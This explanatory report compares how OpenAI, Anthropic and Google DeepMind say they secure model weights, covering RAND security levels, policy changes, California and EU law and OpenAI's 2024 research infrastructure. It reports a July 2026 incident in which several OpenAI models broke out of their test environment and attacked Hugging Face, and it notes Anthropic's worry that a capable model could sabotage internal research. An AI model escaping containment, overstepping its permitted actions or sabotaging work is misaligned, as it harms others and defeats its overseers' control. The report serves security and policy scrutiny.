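# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they isolate their model weights

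## Model weights, isolation and the published documents

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored as files, and anyone with the files and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, keep the weights of their strongest models private. Each has published a partial account of how it protects the files, including how far it separates them from the networks its researchers use for other work. These accounts date from July 2023 to August 2026. Some describe measures already in place, and others describe what a company commits to do or would like the industry to develop.

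### Weights and checkpoints

A language model produces text through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers that determine the results. Training adjusts the weights gradually, using a huge amount of data, until the outputs are useful. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes the trained weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". For the largest models, these files take up terabytes.

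A training run can last for months, so the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals to avoid losing the work if hardware fails. Researchers also load checkpoints to test a model partway through training or to start a new round of training from that point. One model can therefore have many checkpoints, and a thief does not need the last one. A late checkpoint may have most of the finished model's abilities and may predate the training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

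Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, made this comparison in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which much later discussion of the subject relies on. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

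The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because many of them are not in the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, which are separate models that read what users type and what the main model answers, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. These classifiers, and the monitoring systems that later look for patterns of misuse, run on servers that Anthropic controls or supervises. Someone who runs a stolen copy on other machines runs it without them. The thief does get the model's trained tendency to refuse, but the policy that Anthropic reproduces in the same document refers to the "likely ease" of removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The NTIA, a US government agency, noted a similar effect with weights that developers publish on purpose,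 because people who run a model on their own computers are harder to monitor than people who use it through a website.

A developer cannot revoke copied weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. RAND wrote in 2024 that a leading model had leaked permanently at least once, and perhaps twice, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Why the files stay online

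OpenAI says that model weights differ from other high-value software because they need to be available online. Owners can keep some other digital secrets offline, and OpenAI gives the examples of the master keys that underpin secure websites and cryptocurrency "cold wallets". Weights are useful only while computers are running them. ChatGPT customers send their requests to machines that hold the weights, and researchers developing the next model need weights on the research machines too.

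RAND listed five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, use by the company's own staff, service to the public, and installation on another organization's premises. Each has its own users and software. Research is hard to secure because the work changes from week to week. Engineers who study a model's internals also often use debugging tools that read all the weights, and these tools can usually copy the weights too.

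Isolating model weights is easier than it sounds, for two reasons. Most people who use a model, including most employees, need only its answers, not the files. The files are also very large, so copying them takes time and creates noticeable traffic. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), contrasts this with the ideas behind a model, which can leak in a conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A company cannot confine what its researchers know to a few guarded servers, as it can with weights.

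### From the office network to the air gap

Isolation is a matter of degree. An ordinary office network provides little of it, because laptops, email, shared drives and web browsers can all connect to one another and to the internet. If the weights are on a file server in that network, an attacker who takes over one employee's laptop may need only a few more steps to reach them.

An isolated segment is a part of a connected network that people can reach only by set routes and with permission, and that can send data only where its rules allow. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a research environment of this type, which blocks outgoing traffic unless its destination is on an approved list.

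An air gap is a strict form of isolation that fully separates a network from the internet and from other networks. RAND sketched a version for a researcher who needs unrestricted use of the weights. The researcher would use a computer with no network connection and with USB and Bluetooth disabled, in a room where guards stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. RAND thought this approach was promising for the most flexible kinds of research, but expensive and hard to extend to many people. An air gap also doesn't rule out theft, and RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks in its list of 38 attack methods.

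Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a full air gap around its weights in these documents. OpenAI objected in May 2024 that "airgap" is "an underspecified term" for systems that are connected by nature. Even a closed data center needs some way for administrators to get in. The company favored what it called flexible network isolation, in which AI systems can work without connecting to the internet or other untrusted networks, but conceded that this would not suit internet-facing tools. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks, which implies that it had not yet done so. It presented its new limits on outgoing data as a step in that direction.

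### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much isolation is enough depends on the attacker. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. The report divides attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should withstand attacks in the class with the same number. The figures below come from the full definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

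| Class of attack | Roughly comparable to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; hackers who try many targets at random | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; strong groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
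| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
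| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The classes sort operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimated that the most capable states can each mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations. A company that commits to resisting "state actors" has therefore not specified which class of operation it means. Insiders first appear in OC3, and RAND warned that they are one of the biggest risks to a system built only to SL2.

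Each level has a goal and a benchmark. The goal is an outcome, such as that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders. The benchmark is a list of measures that RAND and its experts judged to be roughly the minimum for reaching the goal. RAND asked the experts to rate how feasible each method of attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. It generally added a defense against a method to the benchmark at the lowest level where the matching attackers scored above 1. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

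The benchmarks require stricter isolation at higher levels, and each level includes all the measures below it. At SL2, the weights must stay on servers, though researchers may copy them within the internal network if every copy has the same protection. SL3 confines the weights to a few centrally managed locations, on machines that run nothing less secure. SL4 requires isolated storage and limits on outgoing data that are enforced in hardware. SL5 requires a completely isolated network, except where the model is serving users. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

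RAND described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every measure for SL3 and still miss the goal, for instance by leaving an unprotected copy of the weights on a forgotten server. It could also reach the goal by other means. When a company states that its security is in line with a RAND level, the reader needs to know whether it means that it has met the goal or that it has implemented the listed measures. An outsider can check the measures much more easily.

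The lists are also less certain at the higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper benchmarks are best read as informed estimates, so a claim to meet SL4 is less well supported than a claim to meet SL2, even if the company has done everything on the list.

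### What the companies have published

The three companies wrote all the documents in the table below about themselves. The table sorts the controls in these documents into three kinds. A reported control is one the company says is in place. A promised control is one it has committed to putting in place, often only if a model reaches a certain level of ability. A proposed control is one the company thinks someone should develop or adopt.

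Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are policies that tie the protection of a model to how dangerous its abilities are. Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* is an early discussion of two-party control, which means nobody can access weights without a second person's consent. The two newest entries followed an incident in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that several OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced changes to its research environment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and published the findings of its investigation eight days later.

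| Date | Written by | Document | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic | *Frontier Model Security* | Mainly proposes practices for AI developers |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* | Proposes six measures |
| May 2024 to April 2026 | Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, successive versions | Promises and recommends |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* | Reports |
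| May 2025 | Anthropic | *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* | Reports; an appendix reprints promises from the policy then in force |
| 2026 | Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026 version | Promises |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* | Reports some changes as made and others as under way; promises more |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI | Technical report on the July 2026 incident | Reports the findings of an internal investigation |

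The labels fit some documents loosely. OpenAI presented its June 2024 post as an outline of its current architecture, but introduced the list of protections for weights with the words "These measures may include". Elsewhere the post says without qualification that access to storage holding weights requires the approval of several people, which supports labelling that control as reported more firmly than the list does. In its post of 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, and that a significant number of research workloads remained paused until it could move them to the new environment. Reading that whole post as a description of a finished system would credit the company with more than it claimed.

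Anthropic's report contains both promises and an account of work already done. The appendix quotes the policy's criteria, which the company "will need to satisfy" when a model is capable enough. The body covers what the company had built by May 2025 and describes the limit on outgoing data, one of the main controls, as preliminary.

### What the companies leave out

OpenAI ends its June 2024 list with systems for detecting intruders who have got past every other defense, and adds that it has "intentionally withheld" the details. An attacker who knows which actions set off an alarm can avoid them, and a decoy file works only on people who do not know it is a decoy. RAND accepted that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly publish, and its SL4 benchmark includes treating details of the weight-protection system as sensitive. But RAND also noted that if theft of a model would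 harm the public, a company's private view of its risks affects people who never get to examine it, and policymakers need enough detail to question the company.

Some gaps in the published documents have causes other than secrecy. Anthropic wrote that it had added more than 100 controls for its 2025 standard, but it described only four at length. It summarized many of the others because space was limited and security professionals already know them. A control missing from a document may therefore be secret, routine or not in place, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

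This limits any comparison of the three companies. If Anthropic describes a limit on the volume of outgoing data and OpenAI does not, OpenAI may still have such a limit that it has not disclosed. Google DeepMind's main document is a policy, so a comparison often has to set its commitments beside the other two companies' descriptions of working systems. The documents' dates also limit comparison. OpenAI called its 2024 account a snapshot that would change over time, and since July 2026 it has reconfigured parts of the environment that the account describes.

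A control may not cover every machine, even when a company reports it plainly. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it is sometimes "vital to allow exceptions" for research, with other protections to compensate. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do in 2025. Neither company stated how many exceptions it had allowed, or whether any applied to systems that hold weights.

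## Which attackers each company undertakes to stop

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind base the security of a model's weights on what the model can do. Each company names in advance abilities that would make a stolen model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and tests its new models for them. If a model has one of these abilities, or may be close to it, the company's policy calls for a stated level of security. Strong security slows research and costs money, so the companies want to use it only for models that would be dangerous if stolen.

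A company's stated security level determines which attackers it commits to stopping. The company can weaken that commitment without removing any controls, by shortening the list of attackers or by turning a requirement into a goal. Anthropic did both between May 2025 and February 2026.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in effect. The policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The baseline, ASL-2, called for security that could "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". ASL-3 called for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

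Anthropic required ASL-3 security for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required this security for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Unless the company could show that a model fell clearly short of both abilities, it had to apply ASL-3 security.

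Anthropic had not yet written its ASL-4 standard, but intended it to protect weights against state-level adversaries. It set ASL-4 as the minimum for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, which it defined as fitting two years' growth in effective computing power into one. Anthropic roughly estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models, counting both hardware and better methods, grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. It also expected to require ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons program.

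For ASL-3, the company listed the attackers it meant to stop and those it did not.

| Attackers in scope | Attackers out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organized cybercrime groups | State-sponsored programs that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new methods of attack or through a compromised insider |
| Terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on software flaws nobody has yet reported |
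| Corporate espionage teams | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it |
| State-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders whom a state has compromised |
| Employees with no access to those systems | |

Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps undergraduates. The argument is weaker for a government that wants the model for another purpose, such as avoiding the cost of training its own.

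Anthropic's ASL-3 standard mostly covers attackers in RAND's classes up to OC3, which includes criminal syndicates and industrial spies. It excludes targeted operations by leading state agencies (OC4 and OC5). But RAND also places insiders with real access in OC3 and expects an SL3 system to stop them, so ASL-3 requires less than SL3.

The policy also set out what Anthropic had to do if a model needed ASL-3 security before it was ready. The company could use an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights in a single-purpose isolated network. If no interim measure worked, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any other model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

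### The exclusion of insiders in May 2025

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new. Until 14 May 2025, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 removed the words "highly sophisticated" and added insiders who act for themselves. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3.

"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not their skill. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as sophisticated, even a junior engineer who knows nothing about hacking. Readers could easily miss the exclusion because Anthropic put it in a footnote. Anthropic's summary of its report on the new protections describes them as guarding weights against "non-state threat actors", a phrase that would ordinarily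 include a disgruntled engineer.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the announcement. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" meant or how many employees could get access to them. Greenblatt guessed that the phrase covered anyone who could work on the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that the company could keep out organized criminals under the new definition, because they typically break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

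On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". In its changelog, the company gave a reason for each of the two abilities that trigger ASL-3. For weapons, it saw the danger as large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft, and that the relatively few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. For a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic mainly worried that the model would sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

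Greenblatt disputed both reasons. People might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread until it reached would-be weapon makers anyway. A model past the research threshold could also speed up AI development for whoever held it, including a careless or hostile rival. And ASL-3 had to be enough for every model below ASL-4. The most capable of these might be close to dramatically accelerating AI progress, and far more attractive to thieves than the models Anthropic had in mind.

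The argument about hacked employees is the hardest to answer from the policy's text. Read strictly, the footnote excludes only insiders who decide to steal the weights themselves. A criminal group that takes over an engineer's laptop is still an outside attacker, and Anthropic still has to stop it. But in both cases the same account does the same things on the company's systems, so a control that can stop a hijacker from copying the weights will usually hinder the account's owner as well. Although Anthropic could detect some hijackings by other means, such as an unfamiliar device or malicious software on the laptop, a company that does not try to stop the account's owner gives up much of its protection against hijackers.

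Anthropic's point about numbers is partly convincing for the weapons threshold, and Greenblatt said he was somewhat sympathetic to it. He thought it did not hold for the research threshold, where he wanted ASL-4 security instead. Only Anthropic knew how many people the exclusion covered, and it had not published the figure.

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security at the time met the new definition but not the old one, in which case the company might have been in breach of its policy before it changed the text. He also listed innocent explanations, including temporary measures that met the old definition but cost too much to keep up. The published documents do not show which explanation is true. Greenblatt also wrote that other companies had worse security commitments. In a separate dispute, critics and Anthropic have disagreed about whether the standard covers staff at the cloud companies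 that run Claude.

### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3 on 24 February 2026. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. Version 3 and its revisions separate what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it describes the industry-wide measures as recommendations and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

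Anthropic now lists most of the stronger weight security as recommendations for the industry, not as its own commitments. For a model that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. This is more than it asks of the industry, which it thinks needs precautions against opportunistic theft. For more capable models, Anthropic recommends stronger security to the industry than it promises itself.

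One of the higher thresholds covers a model that can stand in for the world's few leading specialists in designing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic recommends that developers of such a model have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.

The difference is larger for a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4, enough that even attackers backed by leading states would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. It recommends that developers also guard against malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans research projects on unusually strong security, and a system that records all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behavior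 by insiders. Its 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security, a standard aimed at state-level attackers, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. The new policy does not require this of Anthropic acting alone.

Anthropic said its reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on all the leading developers, so a company that pauses to improve its security may only let rivals with weaker protections take the lead, and lose its own ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". Under the new approach, a developer should make a strong argument that its model is safe from theft and misuse, and choose the measures that support that argument.

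The old policy contained a version of this reasoning as an exception, which Version 3 made its starting point. In a footnote to the old policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

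Some obligations to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, it will hold back development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. Neither condition applies in the situation the policy was written for, a close race in which some rivals have weak security. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

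In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the change left "almost no meaningful commitments" about decisions to release models. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one. He sympathized with Anthropic for being unable to foresee every line it should refuse to cross, but thought it a bad sign that the company could not name any.

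Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that describes its security measures, how well they work, and any noteworthy departures from what earlier reports described. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions. These duties make it easier to see when security has weakened, but they do not oblige the company to stop when that happens.

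### The security goals in the roadmap

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic will report whether it meets them, and says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. The main security goal is to make "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across the company's systems by 1 July 2027. Anthropic has withheld parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot count the improvements for themselves.

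The goals are flexible, as one Anthropic project shows. In April 2026, Anthropic began two ambitious security research projects, one of them a trial of research under extreme security. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the staff could work on the general improvements. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

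By October, Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the first phase. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much such security would reduce productivity. It had examined which systems would take longest to adapt to an air gap, but had not built matching physical security. Anthropic planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future", and had started to introduce controls from the trial into its working systems.

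Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, including the research projects and the recording of all critical development work. It does not name its general security improvements among those goals, and they are due in mid-2027. By Anthropic's own estimate, a model for which it recommends SL4 security could therefore exist before these improvements are finished, and Anthropic does not describe them as reaching SL4.

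### The training delay of November 2026

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", where alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The company wanted the time primarily to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights.

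Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the six-week delay, which he called very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects, including alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

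The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down to secure its weights even when no fixed rule requires it. By delaying, Anthropic also admitted that its security in November fell short of what it wanted for its next model. But the paragraph doesn't specify any security measure, RAND level or class of attacker that the higher standard has to defeat, so an outsider could not tell in January whether Anthropic had met the standard or had simply reached the date. The October roadmap is a better guide to the work itself. It added goals for the physical security of data centers and for the security of the machines' underlying software, because Anthropic is building more data centers of its own.

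Amodei also wants governments to impose the kind of rule that Anthropic no longer imposes on itself. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026), he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is consistent with the argument behind version 3, since a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors.

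### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, said that Google DeepMind would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" if a model's abilities advanced faster than its protection. Those protocols included more precise tests of whether the model was close to a dangerous ability. The company could therefore test more carefully instead of stopping, as long as no model reached a dangerous ability without suitable security. The framework outlined five levels of protection for weights, from ordinary corporate security to a level at which people generally cannot access the weights, but Google had not yet decided which abilities required which level.

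Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and recommends a security level for each. The security levels use RAND's numbering.

For the three kinds of misuse it covers, Google recommends "Security Level 2+". This starts from RAND's SL2, which should stop a professional hacker looking for an easy target, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The additions may include:

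- a team dedicated to insider risk, and background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- checks of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, or confined environments, for processing material from untrusted sources
- simulated attacks by skilled and well-funded intruders
- a search for intruders, with staff ready to respond around the clock

Google explains why it stops there. It says the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to match an OC3 group's ability to steal weights. This assumes the thief and the eventual user are the same. A stronger group could steal the model for profit and sell or publish it, the route to wide spread that Greenblatt described in Anthropic's case. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model,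 but argues that automated defenses and social adaptation would limit the damage, so stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. For models that can manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, it expects harm to develop more slowly and thinks social defenses could work.

Google recommends stronger security for models that advance AI research. Level 3 applies once a model has been used to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than in the past. Measures at this level may include preventing anyone from getting access alone and preventing data from leaving. Google does not recommend a higher level at this point because it expects the acceleration to come from many models working together with other software, which makes any one set of weights less valuable to a thief. Level 4 applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves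 AI, at about the same cost. A thief with enough computers could use such a model to reach far greater abilities quickly, so Google recommends "exceptional security", including further isolation of the weights, despite the cost.

Google says in a footnote that its levels follow RAND's goals and principles, not RAND's benchmarks. This fits RAND's own caution about the benchmarks, but it leaves outsiders little to check. Google introduces its own examples of measures with "may include", and it may decide on the specific measures only when a model reaches the threshold.

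Google will let a model go ahead if the security of its weights reaches the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google can judge lower security adequate because it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar abilities or risks, or because the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The condition applies to further development as well as release, so it takes effect earlier than most of Google's safeguards against misuse, which the company requires only before outside release. Google itself decides whether it has met the condition. It also writes that its security may commonly exceed the recommendations.

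Google justifies this flexibility by arguing that its recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them" and otherwise have limited value to society. It also says the field as a whole must take on Level 4.

The claim is strongest when several companies have equally dangerous models, because a thief will then choose the least protected one, and extra security at Google protects Google's property more than it protects the public. It is weaker when one company is ahead, because that company's security alone then determines whether a thief can get such a model. Even a few months before others catch up could give defenders time to prepare. The comparison with other companies' models is also dangerous because, if several developers each treat the others' security as good enough, all of them can stay at the level of the weakest, and none has a reason to improve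 its security first. This is somewhat less of a risk under Anthropic's policy, because the company promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever others do.

### OpenAI's High and Critical standards

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard once a model reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, the company commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level.

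OpenAI's High standard covers controls such as layered defenses, limits on access, secure software development and audits. Unlike Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, it does not specify which attackers the company must stop and which it need not, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI is expected to stop a determined state or a trusted engineer. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is the most direct such promise in the three companies' policies. However, OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard and meeting it. It may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting them, it must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

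The table groups abilities that the companies define differently, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's.

| What the model can do | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan, 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | Level 2+ | High standard |
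| Replace leading weapons experts or greatly help a state program | ASL-4 expected | ASL-3 or better; recommends about SL4 to the industry | No separate level | Halt until a Critical standard exists |
| Greatly assist severe cyberattacks | No fixed level | No fixed level | Level 2+ | High standard; halt at Critical |
| Speed up AI research | ASL-3, if it can replace an entry-level researcher | No separate level | Level 3 | High standard |
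| Automate AI research or accelerate it dramatically | ASL-4 at least | Research projects and monitoring; recommends about SL4 to the industry | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it | Halt until a Critical standard exists |

For a model that helps novices build weapons, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind undertakes to stop a leading state that specifically targets the model. Google DeepMind's aims for Level 2+ include stopping insiders, at least in general terms, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

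### Legal duties in California and the European Union

California and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties, though neither prescribes a RAND level. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. They may redact details to protect their security or trade secrets. Violating the law can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

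California's SB 53 lets developers decide how strong their security should be but requires them to follow what they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less or write vaguely. Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Otherwise, that provision does not require a company to report the theft at once. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically change its obligations under the law.

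The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply, and all three companies signed it. Signatories must define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. Signatories must also adopt the measures listed in an appendix, or others that achieve the same ends. A model is exempt if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one.

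The European code comes closer than SB 53 to setting a minimum list of attackers. It makes no exception for insiders who have access to the weights, a group that Anthropic removed from ASL-3 two months before the code appeared. Signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore know which attackers each company has undertaken to stop in Europe, while the public has to rely on the companies' own policies.

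## The networks and storage where weights are kept

To protect its weights, a company has to decide which machines may hold them and control the routes to those machines. In June 2024, OpenAI gave the most detailed description of how it does this. Anthropic has published a shorter list of measures, and Google refers readers to the infrastructure that also runs Search and Gmail.

### OpenAI's research environments in 2024

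In 2024, OpenAI built its research systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It wrote that it had created "a series of research environments" for developing and securing its most advanced models. Each would have its own machines, storage and network rules. OpenAI also kept its training methods there, but considered unreleased weights the most important to protect.

Researchers connected to these environments through a VPN, an encrypted connection that lets a distant computer join a private network. They logged in through Entra ID, Microsoft's account management service, which can ask for more proof of identity if a login looks unusual. Entra ID also checks the use of tokens, small pieces of data that a computer keeps after login to show other services who the user is. Thieves often steal tokens to avoid logging in.

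Inside the environments, OpenAI ran its work with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a large group of machines. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the files it needs and partly separates it from other programs on the same machine. OpenAI used two of Kubernetes's controls:

- Role-based access control lets each person or program take only the actions that its role requires. Someone who starts training runs, for example, does not also need to be able to change the network rules.
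- Admission policies check a new container before it starts and can reject it. OpenAI's policies limited the container's privileges on the machine and its access to the network.

Admission policies matter because containers on one machine normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that has too many privileges, or that exploits a flaw in the kernel, may escape its container and read the memory of other containers, which could hold weights. For "some higher-risk tasks", OpenAI also used gVisor, which puts a second, more limited kernel between the program and the real one. It did not list those tasks or explain why it didn't use gVisor for the rest. A likely reason is lost efficiency. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, a sandbox such as gVisor can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage.

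OpenAI stored the weights in Azure storage accounts. These accounts normally have an internet address, though opening them requires credentials. OpenAI connected the accounts to its own network with private links, so that requests for weights could stay off the internet. If the internet address is also switched off, a thief with a stolen password still has to get inside the network to use it. OpenAI wrote only that private links "reduce exposure to the Internet", without saying whether it had switched off the address. Anyone requesting weights also had to pass Azure's login and permission checks, and more than one person had to approve the permission.

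Programs need passwords and cryptographic keys too. If an engineer writes a key into a program's code, everyone who can read the code can use the key. OpenAI kept these secrets in key management services, which release them only to authorized people and programs.

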